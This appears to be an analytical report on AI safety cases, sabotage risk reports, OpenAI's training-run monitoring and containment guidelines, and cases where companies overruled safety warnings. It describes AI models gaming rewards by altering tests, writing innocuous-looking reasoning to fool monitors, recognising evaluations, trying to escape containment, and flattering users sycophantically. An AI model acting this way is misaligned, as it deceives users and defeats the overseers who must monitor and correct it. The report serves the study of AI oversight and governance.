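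According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the authors' framings and METR disagreed with some details, but both accepted that the risk was very low. He described the disagreements only in general terms, and an executive who reads only that "both reviews agreed" learns even less. Disagreements about framing can greatly affect later decisions. For example, the authors might think the risk is low because the model has no harmful goals, while a reviewer thinks it is low because the company monitors the model closely. Both would sign the same conclusion, but only the reviewer would object if the company cut back its monitoring to save money.

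The two reviews are also weaker evidence than two independent tests, since both groups relied largely on information from Anthropic. METR could question staff directly, which reduces this problem. With only the authors' text, METR could have judged whether the conclusion followed from the claims, but not whether the claims were true.

The report took about six months. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, so its executives could not have used the finished report to decide on the release. It could still help them decide whether to keep the model in use, what to repair and how to prepare for the next one. Bowman valued the work partly because it showed what needed fixing. Besides the file permissions, it revealed that Anthropic had not prioritized a method for examining a model's inner workings that could have made part of the argument much stronger. He thought later reports could be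 finished faster by reusing this work, and he advised other developers to start very early.

### From one model to the whole company

At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, the same month it released the model. The delay between a model's release and its report had fallen from months to weeks at most.

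Anthropic's policy did not strictly require this report, because it called for a written argument about misalignment only for models that had crossed the threshold for automated research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but it was uncertain and did not want to rely on that judgement alone. If the judgement was wrong, the company would at least have examined the danger. When a report is due either way, managers also gain less from deciding that a model is just below the threshold.

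A report on one model can still mislead an executive who approves several, because each risk looks small on its own. Suppose a company has five models in use, and its safety team estimates that each has a one in 2,000 chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The combined chance is about one in 400, or 0.25 per cent, per year. Greenblatt thought a high-assurance safety case should allow roughly that much risk over the company's whole lifetime, so this company would reach the limit in a year.

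Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy addressed part of this problem by introducing risk reports that quantify risk across all the models the company has deployed. The August 2026 Risk Report is one of these. When Anthropic has to explain in such a report why it put a much riskier model into internal use, management is assessing its own decision, but the directors and trustees can compare the explanation with what management told them at the time.

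Figures are clearer than words such as "very low", which one reader could take to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million. But nobody can calculate the chance of catastrophic sabotage from past cases, so any figure is an expert's estimate. An executive needs to see how far apart the experts' estimates were and which assumption would change the figure most, because a single number on its own looks more certain than it is.

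### The evidence OpenAI wants before training continues

The pilot came months after a model's release. On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with its agents, OpenAI published guidelines for a much earlier stage. They describe the documentation OpenAI wants before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

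The technical part sets out what the training team would need to show. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* grouped the measures into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training starts with the tasks. A model sometimes gets its reward through a trick the designers did not intend, such as altering a test so that its program passes, and rewarding that trick teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI therefore suggested having AI agents and people check the training data, and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment.

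Two further measures would make the evidence more reliable. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate at which the run must stop, because good behaviour in a test means little if the model knows it is a test. They should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write harmless reasoning while doing something else, which would deprive human monitors of one of their best sources of information.

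OpenAI recommended testing containment by using versions of the model from the training run to attack the sealed environment and every service the model can reach, such as a store of saved web pages. Engineers can then fix any weaknesses the attacks expose. The company also wanted agents' activity logs kept in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can trust them.

Monitoring should happen live and have high recall, meaning it catches most misaligned actions. High recall usually comes with many false alarms. Suppose a run involves a million actions, 100 of them misaligned, and a monitor catches 95 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for every misaligned action it catches. The person on call may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, and dismissing them would also defeat OpenAI's plan to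 pause a run automatically when nobody answers a high-priority alert. Readers of a safety case therefore need the false alarm rate as well as the recall.

### Dissent, vetoes and performance reviews

OpenAI's operational guidelines cover who has to agree. In an invented example of how the proposed procedure would reportedly work, a training team wants to continue a run for four more weeks and argues in its safety case that the model cannot reach the internet. Someone outside the team points out in a dissent report that the store of saved web pages fetches new pages on request. The team has to respond, and might block those requests, show that they are harmless, or admit that this part of its argument has failed.

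Several senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company considers safety in those leaders' performance reviews. The board's safety committee also has access to the safety case. The training team plans how it would pause the run if new facts invalidated the argument, for instance if the model got a message out through the store in the third week.

Individual vetoes would be a large change from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under which leadership could reject its advisers' recommendation. Suppose five leaders review a safety case with a serious flaw, and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one vetoes it is about 83 per cent. If each also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound cases, the five together would block about 23 per cent of them. This assumes that the leaders read enough to find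 different problems. If all five see the same short summary and it omits the flaw, they are no more likely to catch it than one leader would be.

Performance reviews could reduce the pressure to launch, but a penalty for harm would have to be large. In the earlier example, an executive who owned 1 per cent of the company and stood to lose a $500,000 launch bonus gained from delay only if a failure would cost the company more than about $338m. If the executive would also lose $500,000 when a flagged model turned out to be defective, that threshold would fall only to about $288m, because a delay would certainly forfeit the bonus, while the model has only a 30 per cent chance of being defective. The penalty would have to be nearly $1.7m to cancel out the bonus.

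The company could instead judge executives on whether they read the dissent in the safety case, which questions they asked and whether they checked the answers. It can assess this within weeks, without waiting to see whether the model causes harm. This approach also protects an executive who delayed a model that later proved sound. But an executive can ask good questions for the record and approve the run anyway, so someone would still have to judge whether the reasons for approval were good enough.

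### What was in use by November

OpenAI described its September guidelines as initial. thezvi wrote that the company was "attempting to implement" its vision and that fully implementing the real versions of these measures would be "miles ahead" of current practice. In the 18 November post, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

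| Element | September guidelines | Practice described in November |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Needed before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Introduced, with stronger evidence of alignment |
| Review between stages | Outside their scope, which is training | Required before a model moves to the next stage |
| Containment | Attack the sealed environment and close the gaps | Training inside several layers of isolation; the strongest models keep trying to get out |
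| Monitoring | Live, with high recall and automatic pauses | Most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools |
| Senior review | Dissent report and individual vetoes | Possible review with the Safety Advisory Group; oversight by the board committee |

The stage reviews decide whether the protections as a whole are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. A monitor may be a strong defence in research, where the model works in an isolated system, but a weaker one when employees give the model access to their own files. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown why it could not rely on containment alone, and described its defences as layers that could each limit the damage if another failed.

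Layers, like the three arguments in Anthropic's first plan, help most when they fail for different reasons. But monitoring and alignment testing both depend on what OpenAI calls monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect a mistake or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Korbak and colleagues warned in their letter that monitorability was getting worse and mentioned a drop in Astra-class models. OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly described the same trend. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning therefore needs a date or measurement at which someone checks whether the reasoning is still readable.

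OpenAI described the first assessments by its four outside evaluators as "complementing our safety cases". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research would place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests did not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims like these, so Apollo would be testing individual steps of the argument.

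Apollo may publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress a conclusion, but outside readers, unlike executives with access to the full evidence, may still have to take the evidence on trust.

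Access at OpenAI and Anthropic differed. thezvi thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot. It also reported that Anthropic was giving METR "employee-like access" that excluded some categories of information, such as its model designs. Those designs matter for a safety case because a new design can make a model's reasoning harder to read.

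### The objection from safety engineers

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Early papers on frontier AI recommended them partly because industries such as nuclear power had used them. Feakins and colleagues reply that those industries' record is no reason to trust an AI safety case that leaves out the techniques they use.

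Their main complaint is that much of the writing on frontier AI has concentrated on testing a finished model before its release, whereas in safety engineering a team works on the case from the first design until the system goes out of service. The team identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces the risk and keeps monitoring it, and then sets out the argument. This work often changes the design. Airliners are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one part of the argument. A developer that only tests a finished model and finds no problem has much less evidence that the model is safe.

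The comparison has limits. Aircraft designers can predict how a wing will behave from well-understood physics and long experience, but an AI developer often can't predict what a change in training will do until it has trained the model, so it has to rely more on tests. That explains some of the difference between the two fields, but it does not excuse a developer that never asks at the start whether a design will make the model harder to monitor. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers weighing the risks of a more capable model whose reasoning is obscure, which they could do before anyone builds it.

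Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template for frontier AI gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The two-week drill in the hospital example had a similar gap, because it supported the main claim only if people stayed away after losing their accounts. The group also objects to turning successful arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case should fit one system in one setting and change along with it.

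OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they require the argument during training, when the company can still change the data, the rewards or the environment. They do not cover the original design or the earlier pretraining stage. Separate reviews for research, internal use and release could also repeat another mistake that Feakins and colleagues describe, splitting up decisions that affect each other. For example, a training team might note that a model often recognises when it is being tested, and the release team might then rely on test results without seeing the note. The company could prevent this by using one document for all the stages and keeping every unresolved doubt in it.

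Anthropic's pilot has mixed results in this comparison. It looked for hazards pathway by pathway and examined how the organisation would respond, which is closer to safety engineering than a list of test scores, but it finished after the release. Anthropic conceded the point about rigour by choosing the name "risk report", but that doesn't settle whether stricter methods would have improved the decision.

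### Writing for approval

A safety case may also do harm if a team writes it to win approval. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation already meant to do. In a related objection about AI, Greenblatt thought that safety cases had bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. They do not accuse AI researchers of wanting automatic approval, and they acknowledge that many of the tests are rigorous.

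The two positions are closer than they sound, but the incentive that worries Greenblatt remains. A team that wants its training run to continue chooses which claims to make, what order to present them in and how to word the doubtful ones. It can write forty pages about the filter and one sentence about the accounts without saying anything false. Collecting evidence carefully does not change which answer the team wants.

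A dissent report is the most direct remedy in OpenAI's proposal because it gives someone else the job of finding that sentence and requires the team to reply to what they find. Anthropic's stress-testing critique did something similar for the pilot. Experiments are needed to learn whether people take assigned dissent seriously, but some conditions are clear from the procedure. The dissenter needs the raw results as well as the finished argument, and enough time to run a check. The leaders need to read the dissent in the dissenter's own words, together with the reply. If the training team summarises both, it can soften the criticism before anyone with a veto sees it.

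Employees who dissent also have to feel safe doing so. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a reply in which OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this and, according to Hindustan Times, say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

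Either account creates a problem for the next person who writes a dissent. Technical criticism of a frontier model often needs advice from outside experts, and Tomek Korbak, one of the three, said the company told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and dissenters who follow the rules. Without them, a cautious employee may limit their criticism to what the training team has already put in the document.

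A dissent report also cannot help when leaders believe it but go ahead because a rival is close behind. A veto could help if at least one leader gave the danger more weight than the race. Late in 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a way to reduce this competitive pressure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a shared capability threshold, so that a company would not fall behind for being careful. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggested criteria centred on whether people could still monitor the models.

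The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play. Measurement is also a problem. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. InfoCom reported that Pachocki, the chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable at practical work while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

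## Cases in which warnings were bypassed, softened or overruled

Company post-mortems, sworn testimony and press reports record how companies handled warnings in a handful of decisions. The most detailed account is OpenAI's own, written after it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened and acknowledges that some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

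The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

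The finished model then went through the company's usual checks. Offline evaluations test a model's personality and its answers to prepared questions on subjects such as maths and coding. Expert testers talk to the model in what staff call a "vibe check". Safety evaluations test mainly for harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small number of customers and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

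| Check | What it found | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour | Supported the launch |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Set aside |
| Safety evaluations | No launch test measured sycophancy | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Decided the matter |

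OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching an update that had done well with users and in the evaluations, and withholding it solely because of the testers' subjective impressions. It says it launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong call. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting both the automated evaluations and the A/B tests override the testers' impressions.

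Users' favourable reactions were poor evidence that the model was not sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to pass. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that users like 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 60 per cent of the others. A good A/B result would then raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 to about 14 per cent. If testers feel that something is off in 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 15 per cent of the others, their unease would raise the chance further, to 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how testers' vague unease can be stronger evidence than favourable test results.

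The testers' warning was also incomplete. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of that research had become part of the launch process. Nobody named sycophancy during the hands-on testing, where some of the experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The people deciding on the launch therefore heard that the model felt off but not what the problem was, although colleagues elsewhere in the company could have suggested an answer. A few hours spent asking the testers for examples and showing them to those researchers might have been enough to identify the problem.

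OpenAI had reasonable grounds for discounting its testers' unease. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, that their faults are hard to identify, and that relying on such impressions feels risky when hundreds of other signals look fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and four had turned out well, their unease would have been weak evidence. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and it may never have kept count.

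The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a premature release and collects statements from staff. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, said of the training that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. The decision to launch was a separate mistake.

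Until April, OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and hallucination, in which a model makes things up, had mostly tracked progress and had not blocked launches. The company then promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as formal reasons to stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial with volunteers before some releases.

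The new rule makes a tester's unease a reason to stop, which directly addresses what went wrong. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, who can invoke the rule or whether an executive can overrule it. The company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. That decision is consistent with the promise, but the promise may not have been the reason for it.

The post-mortem is unusually good evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning, since a company has little reason to invent such an admission. It is less informative about who made the decision, because OpenAI writes "we decided" throughout. An outsider cannot tell whether the testers' view reached Sam Altman, the chief executive, or stopped with a product manager.

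### Two disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI, had reviewed that version. The companies had set up the review process in 2021. Microsoft (2023) said that models reaching agreed levels of capability had to go through this review before their first release or later deployment.

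Microsoft first told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After the newspaper published its story, Microsoft corrected itself and acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from the early model without the board's prior review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a later *New Yorker* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

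Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. On that account, the episode was a near miss at most. It still matters for review boards because a partner with a copy of the model can release it to users without the board's approval.

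OpenAI's directors separately complained that Altman had not told them about the Indian test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting on the 2023 boardroom dispute. The summary also reports that in the winter of 2022 he told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If Toner's account is right, the directors had no reason to ask about the other two enhancements because they believed the committee had already approved them.

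The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. In May 2026, the court played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no.

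Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026), a Brazilian report, says that Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that the two men's accounts did not match. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes another part of her testimony, in which she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

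Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to an expert on non-profit boards, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so his reply is not evidence that Altman

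 released the model without a review.

Ilya Sutskever's testimony does not establish it either. He had included the episode in his 2023 memo to the independent directors, based on what Murati had told him. He testified that he had not spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He also conceded that he never had first-hand knowledge of whether Altman opposed the review.

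The evidence therefore best supports the narrower claim that Altman gave Murati a false account of the legal advice. She was a party to the conversation and testified under oath. However, she now runs a rival company, as does Musk, and Kwon's own testimony about the advice would be better evidence than her description of it. If she is right, the procedure allowed a chief executive to pass on someone else's exemption by word of mouth. Requiring the lawyers to send any exemption directly to the safety board in writing would remove this weakness.

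### A compressed test and an edited review

A launch date can prevent a warning even when the review takes place. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fit its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that May, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. One unnamed employee thought the company had failed at the process. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

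In the Sun Journal's version of the story, an OpenAI representative said that the preparedness team, which ran the tests, had the full support of top executives. He also told the *Post* that leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already examined if the tests turned up anything alarming.

Nobody has shown that these tests produced a warning that leaders ignored, but longer tests might have produced one. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and testers have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each day. They have a 41 per cent chance of finding it in five days (1 − 0.9⁵) and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. After a five-day test, the executive would more likely than not receive a clean report despite the flaw, and could not tell that the test had been too short unless the report stated how long the testers had.

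The fallback was still a good idea, because delaying an alarming model is a much smaller setback when an executive can launch the older version instead of launching nothing. But it could only help if the week was long enough for something alarming to turn up.

The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard the previous month because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewing team, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

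Gennai said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg she had then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who agreed to a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public later in March, while under pressure to answer ChatGPT.

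The two accounts are compatible on the most important point, because a document can list more risks than before and no longer contain the sentence in which two specialists advised against the launch. Gennai may have applied the procedure correctly, if it allowed reviewers only to describe risks. The senior leaders would then have had to work out for themselves how worried the reviewers were, which a longer list of risks does not convey. They could have learned it from a page in the reviewers' own words, attached to the edited version.

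It is unclear whether the recommendation would have changed anything. Google's senior group knew that the product had faults, since it asked for disclaimers, and it may have decided that a limited trial was worth the risk. Unnamed employees made the accusations, and a named manager replied to them. Outsiders would need both versions of the document to judge the two accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

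The gravest case concerns a user's account, not a model launch. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence between ChatGPT and Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to police, on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at her former school, and then herself.

The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the flagged conversations in 2025 and that some recommended contacting the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

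Press accounts differ on who decided not to alert the authorities. The Decoder, relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that management decided after the staff discussion, and The Verge gives the same account. Fortune (2026), relying on the same newspaper, reports that the dozen employees debated the question and made the decision themselves. If Fortune's version is right, colleagues disagreed with one another, and executives may not have overruled anyone.

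OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Kayla Wood, a spokesperson, told The Verge that the logs showed no active or imminent planning of violence.

A threshold of that kind can keep harmless people from being reported to the police. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers look at 10,000 accounts that describe violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A broad rule that refers four of those five and 2 per cent of the rest would report to the police about 200 people who would never have hurt anyone. A strict rule that refers one of the five and 0.1 per cent of the rest would report only about ten such people, but would miss four attackers. OpenAI has not published its own figures. Because of this trade-off, a company might hesitate over a report that trained staff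 recommend, and it should know its own figures before choosing a rule.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

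The complaints make the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no role. In the statement Bond quotes, he does not say who made the decision.

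British Columbia also sued OpenAI, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*, the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for this claim. On this point the suit repeats the earlier reporting and adds no new witness, so the newspaper's report, the articles based on it and the lawsuit are not separate confirmations.

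OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account instead of calling the police, but Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. Banning someone who may be dangerous offline also stops the company from seeing what they are planning on that account. Anyone choosing between a ban and a police referral needed to know how often banned users came back.

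Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April 2026, writing that he was deeply sorry the company had not alerted the police to the account. He did not say how the company had made that decision or whether leaders had overruled their staff, and a spokesperson declined to add anything.

That month OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards, and it published a statement that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is very close to the threshold under which it had decided not to report Van Rootselaar. The company may now apply the threshold more readily, but staff reviewing a similar account could not tell from the wording alone that they should now report it.

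Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not judge these cases themselves, because the people who look at the safety systems also profit from them. A legal duty to report certain threats would take part of the decision away from executives. Lawmakers would also have to set a threshold for reporting, and they would face the same trade-off between missing attackers and reporting innocent people.

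### Objections to sexual and romantic chatbots

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to the American radio station KFGO, that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called that "absolutely false".

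This evidence establishes that someone senior objected, but not why she lost her job or what Altman or the other leaders thought of her argument. They might have rejected it, accepted part of it by tightening the age checks, or never discussed it with her.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in a child-safety lawsuit against the company. Safety staff had warned that Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play a character, could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for a control that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI product had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

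Meta accused the state of quoting selectively and said Zuckerberg had directed that explicit companions not be available to younger users. Both accounts may be true, since a chief executive can forbid explicit content and still reject a parental control. The messages were written at the time of the decision, so they are better evidence than later recollections, but the state's lawyers chose which ones to file. The same month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

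Evidence about xAI, Musk's AI company, is weaker. In January 2026, CNN cited an unnamed source as saying that Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok, the company's chatbot. Grok had just caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people. A general dislike of restrictions does not show that Musk received a particular warning and dismissed it.

### What kind of failure each case was

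The evidence allows a firm choice between lost, disbelieved and outweighed in only some of these cases.

| Case | Most likely failure | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Disbelieved; related research was lost | A record of how often testers' earlier doubts had proved right |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Lost, because users got the model before the review | OpenAI's advice to Microsoft, and Microsoft's reply |
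| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Unclear; possibly an attempt to avoid a review | The safety board's records and Kwon's testimony |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | No known warning; the launch date limited the search for one | The test plan before and after the company set the date |
| Bard, 2023 | Partly lost in editing, then perhaps outweighed | The document before and after Gennai's changes |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | Disbelieved or outweighed | The name of the decision-maker and the written reasons |
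| Adult mode, 2026 | Unknown | Any reply by leaders to the objection |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Outweighed | The full set of messages |

OpenAI says its leaders or staff did not alert the police in the Tumbler Ridge case because they did not think the danger was imminent. If so, better advice on assessing threats might have changed their minds. The plaintiffs say executives put the company's image first, in which case better advice would have made no difference. Closing the account, not alerting the police and later apologising are consistent with both explanations.

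Most of the missing evidence is easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later. Someone would have to write down who made the decision, what they had read and why they disagreed with the staff. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to have such a record. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute there isn't one, so a court has to compare three people's memories of a conversation.

These cases, like the public complaints by staff, cannot show how often leaders overrule sound warnings. They became public because something went wrong, someone complained or a lawsuit forced the release of documents, so a company with two known failures may have overruled ten warnings or a hundred.

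The sample also includes few cases in which leaders overruled a warning and turned out to be right. If testers had disliked the April update but users had been happy with it, OpenAI would have had no reason to write about it. Warnings that a middle manager drops rarely appear either, because executives never learn of them and the tester may assume that someone considered them. Six of the eight cases in the table involve OpenAI, which has faced a long trial and heavy press attention and has published a candid account of one of its own mistakes. A company with fewer cases on record may be more careful, or fewer of its documents may have reached a court.

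## Cases in which findings delayed or stopped work

Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI developers announced about a dozen decisions to restrict, delay or stop work on a model. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, which benefit when customers, regulators and future shareholders think they are careful. A company that paused one model and overruled a warning about another would probably announce only the pause.

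### Anthropic's precautions with two models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy at the time required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but wrote that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

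The finding changed the conditions of the release but, as far as outsiders know, not its date. Anthropic added filters that block help with such weapons and tightened its protections against theft of the model's weights. Filters of this kind also block some legitimate scientific questions from customers. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have sold the model with weaker safeguards while testing continued, though nobody knows whether that would have led to an attack.

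When Anthropic released its previous model in February, it warned that the next one might well need ASL-3 safeguards, which gave its leaders and engineers about three months to prepare. About a week before the launch, Anthropic also made the security standard somewhat easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. The decision is still a good example of leaders acting on a doubt.

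In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to selected companies and to maintainers of widely used software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so its leaders restricted the model without being required to.

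The restriction cost Anthropic sales, although announcing that a model is too dangerous for general sale also advertises it. It gave defenders a head start over attackers, who would otherwise have got the model on the same day. That head start was most valuable at the beginning and would shrink as other developers built models with the same skills. In both cases, an internal finding led the company's leaders to act before anyone outside the company had reported harm.

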